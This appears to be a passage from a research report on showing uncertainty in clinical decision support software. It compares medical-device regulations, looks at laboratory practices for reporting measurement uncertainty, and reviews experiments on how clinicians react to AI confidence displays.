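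The draft's examples of performance measures have a similar gap because none of them measures calibration alone. The nearest is mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and actual values, which can be misleading. Suppose 30 of 100 patients have sepsis. Software that gives all 100 a risk of 30% is perfectly calibrated and has an error of 0.21. Software that gives the 30 with sepsis a risk of 60% and the other 70 a risk of 10% is badly calibrated, but its error is only 0.055 because it separates the two groups well. The second product is far more useful, but a clinician who took its "60%" literally would underestimate the risk, since every patient given that score has sepsis.

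Perplexity is the only listed measure that explicitly concerns uncertainty. It measures a language model's uncertainty about the next word, which can differ from its uncertainty about the diagnosis. A model that splits its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" is uncertain only about which name to use for the same condition.

The IMDRF is firmer about testing with users, and considers it essential to check that they can understand a device's outputs, recognise its limitations and use it effectively to make decisions. One method it suggests is silent testing, in which the software runs but clinicians do not see its results. This can show whether the software fits into a hospital's routine, but not whether users understand the output.

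Another suggestion is to investigate cases where clinicians often override a model that seems to be performing as expected. This could reveal underreliance or a confusing display. It would not catch overreliance, because following wrong advice leaves no override in the log.

The draft also lists information overload and "verification fatigue" as risks, and warns that complex outputs can overburden users in an emergency. A maker who shows the probability of error to reduce one risk could therefore increase another. For a sepsis alarm, this favours a short flag over a numerical range. But the IMDRF leaves the choice to makers and describes the draft as neither regulation nor guidance.

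### The regimes side by side

In the table, "required" means a binding rule makes the item mandatory for at least some CDS, and "recommended" means an official text, even a draft, encourages it. "Silent" means the texts do not expressly call for it. Performance and calibration count even if the maker reports them only to a regulator, but a notice about input counts only if it reaches the clinician during use. Abstention counts if a text calls for the software to withhold doubtful results or for the maker to account for results the software withholds. The IMDRF rows show what its members have agreed on, and national rules in Australia and Asia may go further.

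| Regime | Performance statement | Calibration | Case-level uncertainty on screen | Notice of missing or unusual input | Abstention | Evidence that users understand the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Required for some products, otherwise recommended | Recommended, for FDA reviewers | Silent | Recommended for exempt software | Recommended, in test results | Required for some products, otherwise recommended |
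| European Union | Required | Silent | Silent, though the AI Act's oversight duty may support it from 2028 | Silent, though the manual must cover known limitations | Silent for professional users | Silent, apart from general risk management |
| Canada (2023 draft guidance) | Recommended | Silent | Silent, though an estimate may go to the regulator | Silent | Silent | Recommended, as one kind of clinical evidence |
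| Joint transparency principles (UK, US, Canada) | Recommended | Silent | Recommended, on one reading | Recommended | Silent | Recommended |
| IMDRF principles (2025) | Recommended | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Recommended |
| IMDRF draft framework (2026) | Recommended | Silent, though named as a risk | Silent, though named as a risk | Silent, though named as a risk | Silent | Recommended |

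Regulators ask for group-level figures in documents far more often than for case-level uncertainty on screen. They call for a performance statement in all six rows of the table. They call for case-level uncertainty only in the joint principles, and only if "outputs" there means results for individual patients.

The agreement across the six rows is less impressive than it looks, because the same few regulators helped write most of the documents. The FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA wrote the joint principles, and their 2021 text became the IMDRF's ten principles. The Canadian row covers guidance and not the regulations behind it, so the absence of "required" there doesn't mean that Canadian law is lax.

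The pattern is probably partly due to how device review works. A reviewer can check a sensitivity figure once, before the product goes on sale, but a range changes with every patient, and there is no agreed way to calculate it. A regulator that required ranges today would have to choose a method or accept whatever makers chose. Health Canada's proposal avoids this by letting makers choose the method but requiring them to justify it, which could be a sensible first step for other regulators.

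In both the United States and Canada, makers give some of the most relevant information only to the regulator. Makers who follow the draft guidance will already have done the analysis, so requiring them to publish it in the labelling would add little cost. Requiring them to display uncertainty beside each result would cost more, because they would also have to design the display and test it with clinicians.

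Warnings about missing or unusual input have more official support than ranges. The FDA recommends such warnings for exempt software, and the joint principles extend similar advice to regulated devices. Warnings about missing data also avoid the problem of choosing a method. Warnings about unusual input are harder, because someone has to decide how unusual a patient's data must be before the warning appears.

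Five of the six rows call for some evidence that users understand the output. This testing could also cover a product's confidence display, so regulators would not need a new kind of study to find out whether clinicians can read one. But clinicians who understand a display may not make better decisions with it, since a nurse could correctly explain what "30% (18% to 45%)" means and still treat the patient exactly as before.

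## What laboratory test reporting shows

Every day, clinicians read laboratory reports that print a comparison range beside results such as potassium and creatinine. These reports are the closest existing precedent for a confidence display, but the range does not indicate how accurate the result is. Laboratories calculate the result's uncertainty separately, and neither American law nor the main international standard for medical laboratories requires them to print it.

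### Two ranges that are easy to confuse

A laboratory sets a reference interval by testing a group of healthy people and finding the range that holds the middle 95% of their results. The review *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* gives the group size as 120 people for each age range, race and sex. Many laboratories cannot afford to test that many people, so they check a published interval instead. With 120 people, the limits fall at about the third-lowest and third-highest results, so a few unusual volunteers can move either limit.

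By design, 5% of healthy people fall outside the reference interval on any one test. If a doctor orders 20 tests for a healthy person and the results are independent, the chance of at least one out-of-range result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real tests often rise and fall together, which lowers that chance, but healthy people still average one out-of-range result per 20 tests. Repeating a test may not show whether an out-of-range result is a sign of illness. A muscular man's creatinine, for example, may always be slightly over the limit because that is his normal level.

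Measurement uncertainty is the range within which a sample's true value probably lies, given the method's error. *Measurement Uncertainty Guide* (Gulati and Becker, 2026), written for laboratories accredited by the College of American Pathologists, gives the example of a fasting glucose of 124 mg/dL with a 95% range of 118 to 130. Doctors diagnose diabetes at 126 or more, normally after a second test, so this patient's true value could be above or below that threshold. The reference interval, which ends at about 99, shows only that 124 is high for a healthy person.

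The simplest way to estimate the uncertainty is to measure the same control material many times. In the guide's worked example, a laboratory measured one potassium control 105 times over six months and got a mean of 4.69 mmol/L with a standard deviation of 0.31. Multiplying 0.31 by 1.96 gives a 95% range of ±0.61, so if a patient's result is 4.7, the true value could be anywhere from about 4.1 to 5.3. The upper limit for healthy adults is around 5, so a patient with a normal result could have high potassium.

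Even the ±0.61 range is an average over time. The standard deviation was 0.54 in March and 0.16 in August, so the range was much too narrow for a patient tested in March and too wide for one in August.

A range is also easy to misstate. The guide gives the glucose result a 95% range of 118 to 130 and a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) of about 5%. But a coefficient of 5% would make the range 112 to 136. The guide's range implies a coefficient of about 2.5%, so the 5% seems to be half the width of the range. ILAC (2021), the global association of laboratory accreditation bodies, recommends a note beside any reported uncertainty stating the probability it covers. CDS makers would need to do the same, since "30% ± 5" could mean a 68% range or a 95% range.

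### What has to appear on the report

The American rules come from the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), and they set strict conditions for reporting results from all but the simplest tests. Under 42 CFR 493.1253, set out in eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, a laboratory that introduces an FDA-cleared test must first show that it can match the manufacturer's accuracy and precision, and check that the manufacturer's reference intervals suit its own patients. For tests that give a number, it must measure two control materials of different concentrations on each day of testing, and it cannot report patients' results unless the controls meet its criteria.

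The rules for the report itself are much less demanding. Section 493.1291 lists what every report must show, including the patient's identity, the test, the result with any units or interpretation, and any problem with a specimen that failed the laboratory's criteria. Reference intervals are not on the list, though the laboratory must make them "available" to the person who ordered the test. It must supply its accuracy and precision figures only if a client asks.

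Another provision in the eCFR makes the laboratory director responsible for ensuring that reports include "pertinent information required for interpretation". A lawyer could argue that this covers the uncertainty of a result near a treatment threshold, but the text does not mention uncertainty.

ISO 15189:2022, the international standard for accrediting medical laboratories, requires a laboratory to evaluate measurement uncertainty where relevant, compare it with a performance target and review it regularly (clause 7.3.4). If a test turns a number into "positive" or "negative", the laboratory must estimate the uncertainty of the underlying number. It must give users information about this uncertainty on request, and its answer must take account of other sources of uncertainty, such as normal variation within the patient.

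The standard's list of report contents omits measurement uncertainty, as the summary in *ISO 15189:2022 Gap Analysis* (2023) by NATA, Australia's laboratory accreditation body, shows. The list includes, where necessary, reference intervals, the limits at which clinicians act, and likelihood ratios. The table compares the two sets of rules.

| Information | CLIA | ISO 15189:2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Result, with units where they apply | On the report | On the report |
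| Problem with the sample | On the report | On the report, if it could compromise the result's clinical value |
| Reference interval | Available to the person who ordered the test | On the report where necessary, unless the laboratory documents a reason to omit it |
| Accuracy and precision of the method | On request | On request, as measurement uncertainty |
| Normal variation within a patient | Not mentioned | Part of the answer when a user asks about uncertainty |

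Laboratories that test water, food or products follow a stricter standard, ISO/IEC 17025. Eurachem's *ISO 15189:2022*, a leaflet from a European network for analytical chemistry, notes the difference. Laboratories that calibrate instruments must always state the uncertainty on their certificates, according to ANSI's *Reporting Measurement Uncertainty*. Testing laboratories must report it when readers need it to interpret the result, which means when it matters to the result's validity or use, when the customer asks for it, or when it affects whether the result meets a specification limit.

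ILAC's examples include regular tests of waste water. A treatment plant whose results are just under a legal limit needs to know the uncertainty to decide whether to change its equipment, so its report should include it. A patient whose glucose is just under the diabetes threshold probably will not find the uncertainty on their report.

One reason for the difference is that a clinician can repeat the test and weigh the result against symptoms. Another is that the method's error is often smaller than the variation within the patient. But some medical decisions depend on a single threshold. *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* gives the examples of drug doses, haemoglobin levels that trigger a transfusion, and an alcohol marker that can affect someone's driving licence.

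The trigger in ISO/IEC 17025 could suit CDS better than requiring a range every time. Software could display the range only when it crosses the threshold for action. With an alert threshold of 10%, a nurse would see the range for a risk of 12% (2% to 40%) but not for a risk of 30% (18% to 45%). This would reduce clutter, though seeing the range would help only where the clinician could resolve the uncertainty.

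### When has a result really changed?

Suppose a patient's creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, rises from 100 to 112 µmol/L between two visits. Failing kidneys could explain the rise, but so could chance, because the method is slightly imprecise and creatinine varies from day to day in anyone. The reference change value is the smallest difference between two results that this ordinary variation is unlikely to explain. *Post-analytical laboratory work*, a set of Croatian national recommendations, gives the formula, which at the 95% level is:

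RCV = 1.96 × √2 × √(CVa² + CVi²)

Here CVa is the variation of the method and CVi is the variation within a person, each a standard deviation given as a percentage of the mean. The √2 is there because both the old and new results vary. If the method varies by 2% and the person by 5%, the last term is √29, or about 5.4%, and the reference change value is about 15%. The rise from 100 to 112 is only 12%, so it may be noise.

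A measured change below the 15% threshold may also be real. If the patient's true level had risen by 15%, the measured change would fall short of the threshold about half the time. A clinician who treated every change below 15% as meaningless would miss many patients whose kidneys were starting to fail.

Leaving out the variation within the patient causes the opposite error. The threshold drops to 5.5% when it is calculated from the method's 2% alone, and the same 12% rise looks like clear evidence of change. A laboratory that printed only its measurement uncertainty could therefore make clinicians more confident in a false alarm. An instability interval that leaves out the developers' choices could mislead them in the same way.

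Both the old and the new test result have measurement error, so a new result can fall outside the range around the old one even when the patient hasn't changed. Gulati and Becker consider only the first result's error in another of their examples, where a glucose result of 262 with a standard deviation of 2 gives a range of 258 to 266. They advise that a result of 265 a month later would not justify a change of treatment, since it falls inside the range. By that reasoning, 267 would count as a change, but the method's error alone can produce a difference of about 5.5. Over a month, the patient's own variation would add far more.

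The threshold depends on who estimates it. *Analytical Imprecision and Reference Change Values for Longitudinal Monitoring* (2026) cites two published values for creatinine, 15.03% and 27.44%. A 20% rise, from 100 to 120, would exceed the first but not the second.

The threshold is higher still when a patient changes laboratories. Gulati and Becker describe a comparison of 35 laboratories in which the average vitamin D result ranged from 19 to 24 across four measurement methods. A patient who changes laboratories could therefore see a result rise from 20 to 24 with no real change in vitamin D. *Estimation of inter-laboratory reference change values from external quality assessment data* (Paal, Habler and Vogeser, 2021) proposes separate thresholds for such patients, based on how much laboratories differ when they measure the same samples. If including those differences raised the variation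 due to measurement from 2% to 5%, the creatinine threshold would rise from 15% to about 20%.

Reference intervals can hide a real change as well as suggest a false one. A man's creatinine could rise from 65 to 95 µmol/L without leaving the normal range, even though this 46% increase is three times the reference change value. According to the Croatian recommendations, the interval is less useful for substances like creatinine, which vary much less within one person than across the population.

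A change in a sepsis score, like a change in a creatinine result, may be normal variation. If the score rises from 30 to 36 in an hour, a nurse needs to know whether jumps of that size are common in patients without sepsis. The software's maker could work this out from stored records. This would be easier to use than a range around each score because it would directly help the nurse judge whether the patient is getting worse.

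### How laboratories and clinicians use the information

*Minimum requirements for the estimation of measurement uncertainty*, by a joint working group of Croatian laboratory bodies, notes that medical laboratories commonly report results without their uncertainty, whereas analytical chemistry laboratories always include it. The British laboratory group TDL supplies the uncertainty for each test on request. Gloucestershire Hospitals (2019) published an explanation for clinicians, which gives the example of a creatinine result of 64 µmol/L whose true value could lie between 61 and 67.

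Many American laboratories could not have reported their measurement uncertainty if asked. *Global Measurement Uncertainty Survey 2015* (Westgard, 2015) collected answers from more than 550 laboratory professionals and analysed the American ones separately. According to Westgard QC, most of the American laboratories did not calculate measurement uncertainty, and equal numbers said that they did and that they did not know. The respondents volunteered, so people interested in the subject were probably over-represented, and the survey is now more than a decade old. Its findings do fit the legal position, since CLIA does not require the calculation and few American laboratories had adopted ISO 15189, which does.

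Padoan, Sciacovelli and colleagues, in *Measurement uncertainty in laboratory reports*, argue that printing the uncertainty of a result on the report could help physicians, even though the standard does not require it. That depends on whether physicians would know how to use it.

A Turkish study suggests that few clinicians would without training. *Utilization of biological variation data in the interpretation of laboratory test results* (Emre, Karpuzoglu and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 399 clinicians in 2018. Laboratory specialists asked open questions face to face, without giving hints, and two biochemists scored each answer independently. About 60% of the clinicians knew that sample handling and the method can affect a result, but only 3.5% knew about random variation within a patient. None used the reference change value. About 91% worked in university or teaching hospitals,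 so doctors elsewhere may know even less.

One question concerned a patient whose cholesterol had risen from 140 to 190 mg/dL, with both results below the limit of 200. Without calculating a reference change value, about 79% of clinicians thought the difference might matter. They were probably right. If cholesterol varies by 6% within a person and the method by 2%, the reference change value is about 18%, and this rise was 36%. The other 21% did not consider the difference significant and may have been falsely reassured by the reference interval.

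In another question, a liver enzyme rose from 40 to 60 IU/L after treatment, against an upper limit of 45. The formula alone would not have given an answer, because the 50% rise exceeds the reference change value if the enzyme varies by 10% within a person, but not if it varies by 20%. Emre and colleagues report that clinicians usually disregard a result slightly over the limit when the patient has no symptoms.

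If doctors really behave that way, many out-of-range flags lead to no further testing, and doctors could treat a serious result that is only slightly abnormal the same way as a harmless one. But interviews record only what doctors say they would do. To measure how flags affect follow-up testing, researchers would need to compare what doctors order for similar results with and without a flag. Flags could lead to many extra tests. If doctors repeated every out-of-range test in 1,000 healthy people who had each had 20 tests, they would order about 1,000 repeats.

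Emre and colleagues suggest a different flag, one that marks a significant change between consecutive results. The laboratory's computer would do the calculation, and the clinician would see only the conclusion. Their study did not test this flag or show clinicians an uncertainty figure. It provides evidence that clinicians do not seek out such information or calculate it themselves, but does not establish whether they would use it if it were included in the report.

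Laboratories often do not find out whether their explanations help. *Interpretative comments* reports a March 2021 survey of 162 of Croatia's 195 medical laboratories. While 92% said that written comments explaining a result added value to the report, 72% had no feedback from physicians on them, and 29% did not add comments. A maker of clinical decision support software could likewise add a confidence display, believe it helps, and never learn whether anyone reads it.

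### When doubt is the result

In genetic testing, a laboratory sometimes reports uncertainty as its main finding. A patient with a family history of breast cancer may have an unusual variant in a gene linked to the disease, and the laboratory may not know whether the variant is harmful. Under a scheme that two professional bodies published in 2015, most American laboratories sort variants into five classes: benign, likely benign, uncertain significance, likely pathogenic and pathogenic.

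The laboratory can be nearly certain that it has read the DNA correctly and still not know what the variant does, so the uncertainty is in the interpretation rather than the measurement. Similarly, a risk model often draws a doubtful conclusion from accurate blood results. The uncertainty is also epistemic, since studies of more families can reclassify the variant years later, and someone then has to find the patient and explain the change.

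The 2015 scheme advises clinicians not to base decisions on a genetic variant classified as "uncertain", so they should manage the patient according to family history and other risks. COMPOSER's "indeterminate" label came with no such instruction. Following the advice protects patients from needless surgery, but a doctor who takes "uncertain" to mean "probably harmful" could still recommend removing healthy breasts or ovaries.

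The label also discards information. In the scheme, "likely" means more than 90% certain, so a variant with a 15% chance of being harmful and one with an 85% chance can both fall in the middle category, and patients with either get the same label. Software that abstains whenever it is less than 90% sure would hide the same difference.

Prenatal screening has a different problem, because even an excellent test can give unreliable positive results. The test looks for chromosomal conditions such as Down's syndrome by analysing fragments of placental DNA in the mother's blood. Suppose it detects 99% of affected pregnancies and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The table shows how the results for 100,000 pregnancies depend on how common the condition is.

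| Frequency of the condition | True positives | False positives | Chance that a positive result is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 99 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 5 | 100 | 5% |

A report that gave only the detection rate and the false-positive rate would be accurate in all three rows but could badly mislead a couple in the last one. In 2022 the FDA warned that patients and doctors were treating such screening results as diagnoses. The couple will want to know how likely it is that a positive result is correct, which is the positive predictive value in the last column. For Down's syndrome, the laboratory can base this value on the mother's age, which strongly affects how common the condition is.

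CDS makers could do something similar with very little new research. If each hospital supplied its own rate of sepsis, the Sepsis ImmunoScore could show, beside its risk category, the probability that a patient in that category at that hospital has sepsis. This probability would still describe a group, but it would be more relevant than the sensitivity in the manual.

In prenatal screening, some blood samples contain too little placental DNA for the laboratory to report a result. This happens more often when the fetus has certain chromosomal conditions, so a missing result is itself a reason to offer further testing. If decision support software abstains for some patients, its maker should check whether those patients are sicker than average. If they are, the software should display a warning to that effect when it abstains.

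### Which laboratory safeguards a risk model could have

A laboratory can give a single figure for its uncertainty about creatinine because a blood sample contains a definite amount, which a better method can measure, and because the error is roughly the same for every sample at the same concentration. The laboratory can therefore measure one control 105 times and apply the error it finds to the next patient's result. By contrast, no better method can reveal a patient's true risk, and a risk model's reliability varies between patients with the same score.

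Other safeguards do have possible equivalents, although none is a perfect match.

| Laboratory safeguard | Possible equivalent for a risk model | What the equivalent would miss |
|---|---|---|
| True value for each sample | None for one patient; observed outcomes in groups | Errors that cancel out within a group |
| Reference material with a known value | Shared set of patient records with known outcomes | Changes in patients and treatment since someone collected the records |
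| Daily controls | Stored test cases that the hospital runs each day | Loss of calibration in current patients |
| Proficiency testing | Outside body that compares hospitals' predictions with outcomes | Problems in hospitals with too few cases |
| Check before first use | Silent trial on local patients | Effect of the score on clinicians' decisions |

Traceability is perhaps the hardest part of laboratory reporting to copy. A laboratory's calibrator has an assigned value, which its maker checked against a more accurate standard, and so on up a chain to a reference method. Rigo-Bonnin, Díaz-Troyano and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of the measurement uncertainty*, explain that this chain, together with measurement uncertainty, makes results comparable across time and place. The chain works because every laboratory is trying to measure the same quantity. Two hospitals can have well-calibrated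 sepsis models that give the same patient different risks, because each model uses different information and was trained on data from different patients. There is no reference method for determining which risk is right.

Daily controls would be the easiest to introduce. Each morning, the hospital could run a few stored records through the software and check that the scores matched the expected ones. With conventional software, any difference would point to a fault, such as an unannounced update. If the stored records passed through the hospital's own data feeds, the check could also catch a change in a laboratory's units. The hospital could then switch the score off until someone fixed the fault, just as a laboratory withholds results when its controls fail. But because the stored records never change, they could all pass while the model became steadily worse for new patients, as happened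 to sepsis alerts when Covid-19 arrived.

Proficiency testing could catch that kind of decline. In the laboratory version, an outside organisation sends the same samples to many laboratories and compares the results. Locally tuned models like Epic's are supposed to score the same patient record differently at different hospitals, so a scheme for risk models would instead have to collect each hospital's predictions and later outcomes and compare the calibration curves. Hospitals would first have to agree on a definition of sepsis. Treatment would also complicate the comparison, since treating a patient after a correct alarm can prevent the event it predicted.

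CLIA requires laboratories to verify, at least twice a year, the accuracy of tests that the official proficiency programme doesn't cover. The quality-control recommendations treat having no comparison with another laboratory as unacceptable. Small hospitals could meet a similar standard for risk scores by pooling their results. Four similar hospitals, for example, would each need only a quarter of the cases that one would need alone.

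Laboratory law also divides responsibility differently from the device rules on CDS. The maker of a test publishes its accuracy, and the laboratory must confirm that figure on its own equipment and keep checking it. A rule that required only software makers to disclose uncertainty would leave out these local checks. For a risk score, they may matter more than the maker's disclosure, because calibration often fails at a new hospital.

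Some American advisers want to extend laboratory law to software. In comments published by CLIAC (2024), the committee that advises the US government on laboratory regulation, a working group favoured adding the algorithm that generates a test result to the legal definition of a "test system". The group also said that CLIA, the US law on laboratory testing, should regulate variant calling, in which software identifies differences in a patient's DNA. Changing the definition could bring laboratory-style checks to a score that a laboratory calculates from a panel of blood markers, but probably not to a sepsis alarm that a hospital runs from its electronic records, since no laboratory issues the result.

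## Experiments that show clinicians the software's confidence

Some experiments have tested what clinicians do when CDS shows its uncertainty, which the interviews about laboratory results did not do. Clinicians usually judge cases online, with a percentage, a range or a phrase such as "strong evidence" beside the software's advice. These displays change how much clinicians trust the software, and sometimes how often they agree with it. There is little sign so far that they make clinicians' decisions more accurate, though most of the experiments are small and some changed other things on the screen at the same time.

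### How researchers measure reliance

Reliance is easiest to measure when a clinician answers twice, once before seeing the advice and once after. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that did this with 223 dermatologists. Each dermatologist rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). The software's rating then appeared, and the dermatologist could move the slider again. The researchers told participants that the software was 80% accurate and arranged for it to be wrong on 5 of the 24 images.

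In 3,399 of the 5,352 cases, the dermatologist's first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong. Only the remaining cases, where one was right and the other wrong, show whether the dermatologist relied on the advice.

| First answer | Software's advice | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 |
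| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 |

Two shares summarise the table:

correct advice adopted = 139 / (139 + 1,245) = 10%

wrong advice resisted = 487 / (487 + 82) = 86%

Appropriate reliance requires clinicians to have high rates of both adopting the software's correct advice and resisting its wrong advice. Either rate alone is easy to achieve, since a clinician who always ignores the software resists all of its wrong advice and one who always obeys it adopts all of its correct advice. When the dermatologists and the software disagreed, the dermatologists changed from a wrong answer to the right one in 10% of cases where the software was right, and from the right answer to a wrong one in 14% of cases where it was wrong. They therefore resisted wrong advice 86% of the time, which looks like good judgement but may mostly reflect a reluctance to change any answer.

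That comparison is a little unfair to the dermatologists because the researchers counted slider ratings from 41 to 60 as wrong for every lesion. A dermatologist who moved from 65 to 58 on a malignant lesion counted as misled, while one who moved from 30 to 58 got no credit for the improvement.

Weight of advice is a finer measure, which shows how far someone moves towards the software's rating:

weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

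A dermatologist who starts at 70, sees the software's rating of 83 and moves to 75 has moved 5/13 of the way toward that rating, which gives the advice a weight of 0.38. The average weight in this study was about 0.1, and it was only slightly higher for correct advice than for wrong advice. The dermatologists' accuracy rose by about one percentage point to 65%, although the software alone was right on 79% of the images.

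The software's rating, for example "83% malignant", looked like a confidence figure, but the researchers had placed it at random, 15 to 25 points from the end of the scale, so it did not indicate whether the advice was right. The study measures reliance well, but it cannot show how a confidence display changes reliance, because every dermatologist saw such a figure. Testing that effect requires some answers from clinicians who see the advice without the display, and a confidence figure that tends to be lower when the advice is wrong.

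### Trust and agreement

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports the experiment that later studies usually start from, which used lay participants. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), the participants accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, as a designer would hope, but their decisions did not improve.

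Skin specialists reacted much less to a similar signal. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) recruited 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists. Each clinician classified the same 15 images, one of which was a repeat, as melanoma or a harmless mole in three rounds at least two weeks apart. They worked alone in the first round and saw the software's diagnosis in the second. In the third, they also saw which features had led to the diagnosis, where those features were on the image, and whether the evidence for each was "strong" or only "some".

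The software counted as confident if it had strong evidence for at least one feature, meaning a calibrated output above 0.7. Clinicians rated their confidence in their own diagnosis and their trust in the software's diagnosis on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Average rating | Software confident | Software uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Own confidence, without the display | 7.54 | 7.47 |
| Own confidence, with the display | 7.82 | 7.69 |
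| Trust in the software, without the display | 6.74 | 6.67 |
| Trust in the software, with the display | 6.95 | 6.96 |

The gap between 7.82 and 7.69 is statistically significant and is the study's main evidence that clinicians noticed the software's confidence. But a gap of 0.07 already existed in the round without the display, perhaps because the images that were hard for the software were also slightly harder for people. The display may therefore account for only about 0.06 of a point on a ten-point scale. Trust should have fallen when the software was uncertain, but it stayed the same.

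Trust ratings rose overall in the third round. Clinicians also agreed with the software more often, in 79.5% of cases compared with 77.1%. Their agreement with its wrong diagnoses rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, but this could be due to chance. Trust rose as much for uncertain diagnoses as for confident ones, so the explanations are a more likely cause than the confidence wording. That wording described the evidence for each feature, so clinicians had to infer that a diagnosis was doubtful from the absence of any "strong evidence".

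*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports a web experiment in which 28 healthcare professionals made decisions about breast cancer using software that showed numerical confidence scores. High scores substantially increased their trust in the software, and low scores reduced both their trust and their agreement with it. The experiment compared answers before and after the display changed (an interrupted time series), so practice or fatigue could explain part of the difference.

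Showing uncertainty can also raise trust overall. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* describes a test in which nine physicians reviewed outlines that software had drawn on spinal MRI scans. Their average trust was 3.2 out of 5 without uncertainty information and 3.8 with it. Among residents, it rose from 2.8 to 3.7. This might be sensible if physicians who can see which edges are doubtful feel safer relying on the rest. They might also have been impressed by a more sophisticated screen. Comparing trust in good outlines with trust in bad ones would help distinguish these explanations.

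Regulators mostly ask for performance statements. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested how clinicians respond to them. The 121 telehealth providers in the experiment read descriptions of patients with sore throats and saw photographs of their throats. For the first four patients, providers had the Centor score, a familiar checklist of symptoms and age. For the next four, they had an AI prediction with one of three kinds of supporting information. One group saw the AI's sensitivity, specificity and predictive values beside those of a rapid strep test.

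The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* reports that the AI received an average trust rating of 4.65 from that group, compared with 4.95 for the Centor score. Across the experiment, providers agreed with the AI more than with the Centor score and made more accurate predictions with it, but they asked for more confirmatory tests. Every group that saw the AI also saw supporting information, so the effect of the performance figures on their own is unknown. The AI's predictions were always correct, so the experiment could not detect overreliance.

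In that study, people trusted the AI less but agreed with it more. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) also found that how reliable physicians said an AI was did not predict how closely they followed its labels. They asked 105 physicians to decide whether to give a drug to 60 fictitious patients, each labelled by the AI as highly or poorly sensitive to it. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups, but the physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, also warns that clinicians' reliance can change while their stated confidence stays the same. A maker's report that users "trust" a confidence display is therefore very weak evidence of how they will use it.

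### Accuracy

Clinicians in the melanoma study were 66.2% accurate on their own, 72.3% with the software's diagnosis, and 73.2% when the software also explained the diagnosis and described its confidence in words. The diagnosis accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and the last increase was not statistically significant.

The outcome was worse in the breast cancer experiment, where high confidence scores led participants to rely on the software too much and their diagnostic accuracy fell. That can happen only if some of the high scores accompanied wrong advice. In such cases, a display intended to prevent overreliance can cause it.

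In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested professional radiologists with and without an AI's predicted probabilities, and with and without background information about the patient that the AI lacked. The background information improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI's predictions did not improve it on average. The experiment compares getting a probability with getting no prediction, so it does not isolate the effect of adding a confidence figure to a diagnosis.

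Wang and colleagues tested their uncertainty score, which identifies the input responsible for the uncertainty, on five medical experts. The experts saw nine images of blood cells, each with the software's classification and an uncertainty score, and said how much they agreed with the classification. Six of the nine classifications were wrong, and the experts agreed with these in 12 of 30 responses. The researchers conclude that uncertainty scores alone do not prevent overreliance on the software.

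The result is less damning than it sounds, because the researchers deliberately chose three wrong classifications with high uncertainty scores and three with low ones. Experts who trusted the scores completely would have agreed with the wrong classification in 15 of the 30 responses, and these experts did so in 12. Nobody saw the classifications without scores, so the experiment can't show whether the scores made experts agree with wrong ones more or less often. With only 30 responses, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 58%, and the range is probably wider because each expert gave six of the responses.

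*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner comparison, with lay participants. Some saw only the software's answer, while others saw its probability for every possible answer. The software was right on six questions out of ten. On visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities were right 60.5% of the time, the best result of four kinds of support, but the differences among the four were not significant. On logic questions from the US law school admission test, people who saw probabilities scored 47.0%, and those who saw only the answer scored 48.5%.

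The logic questions show how a display can make people more sceptical without making them more accurate. People who saw probabilities corrected 35% of the software's wrong answers, compared with 27.5% for those who did not. But they accepted only 55% of its right answers, compared with 62.5%. Over ten questions, they caught an average of 0.3 more errors and rejected 0.45 more right answers. The differences are small enough to be chance, but the trade-off is the same as in the example of radiologists who reject some of the software's mistakes and even more of its correct suggestions.

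In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested hospital staffing software by showing 16 nurses and ward managers its forecasts of staff absences and nursing demand, with and without a shaded band for the 95% prediction interval. The band made no significant difference to how well they identified the days that needed action, but they were already nearly perfect without it, so there was almost no room for improvement.

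The table sets out why each experiment with healthcare staff leaves the effect of the display itself uncertain.

| Experiment | Participants | Accuracy with the display | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 116 dermatology clinicians | No significant change | Explanations appeared at the same time |
| *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* | 28 healthcare professionals | Lower with high scores | Practice and fatigue between stages |
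| Agarwal and colleagues | Professional radiologists | No average change | The probability was itself the advice |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 medical experts | No comparison | Every image had a score |
| Gomez and colleagues | 121 telehealth providers | Better than with a checklist | Every AI group had supporting information |
| Rollwagen and colleagues | 16 nurses and ward managers | No significant change | Main task too easy to improve on |

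### Time and workload

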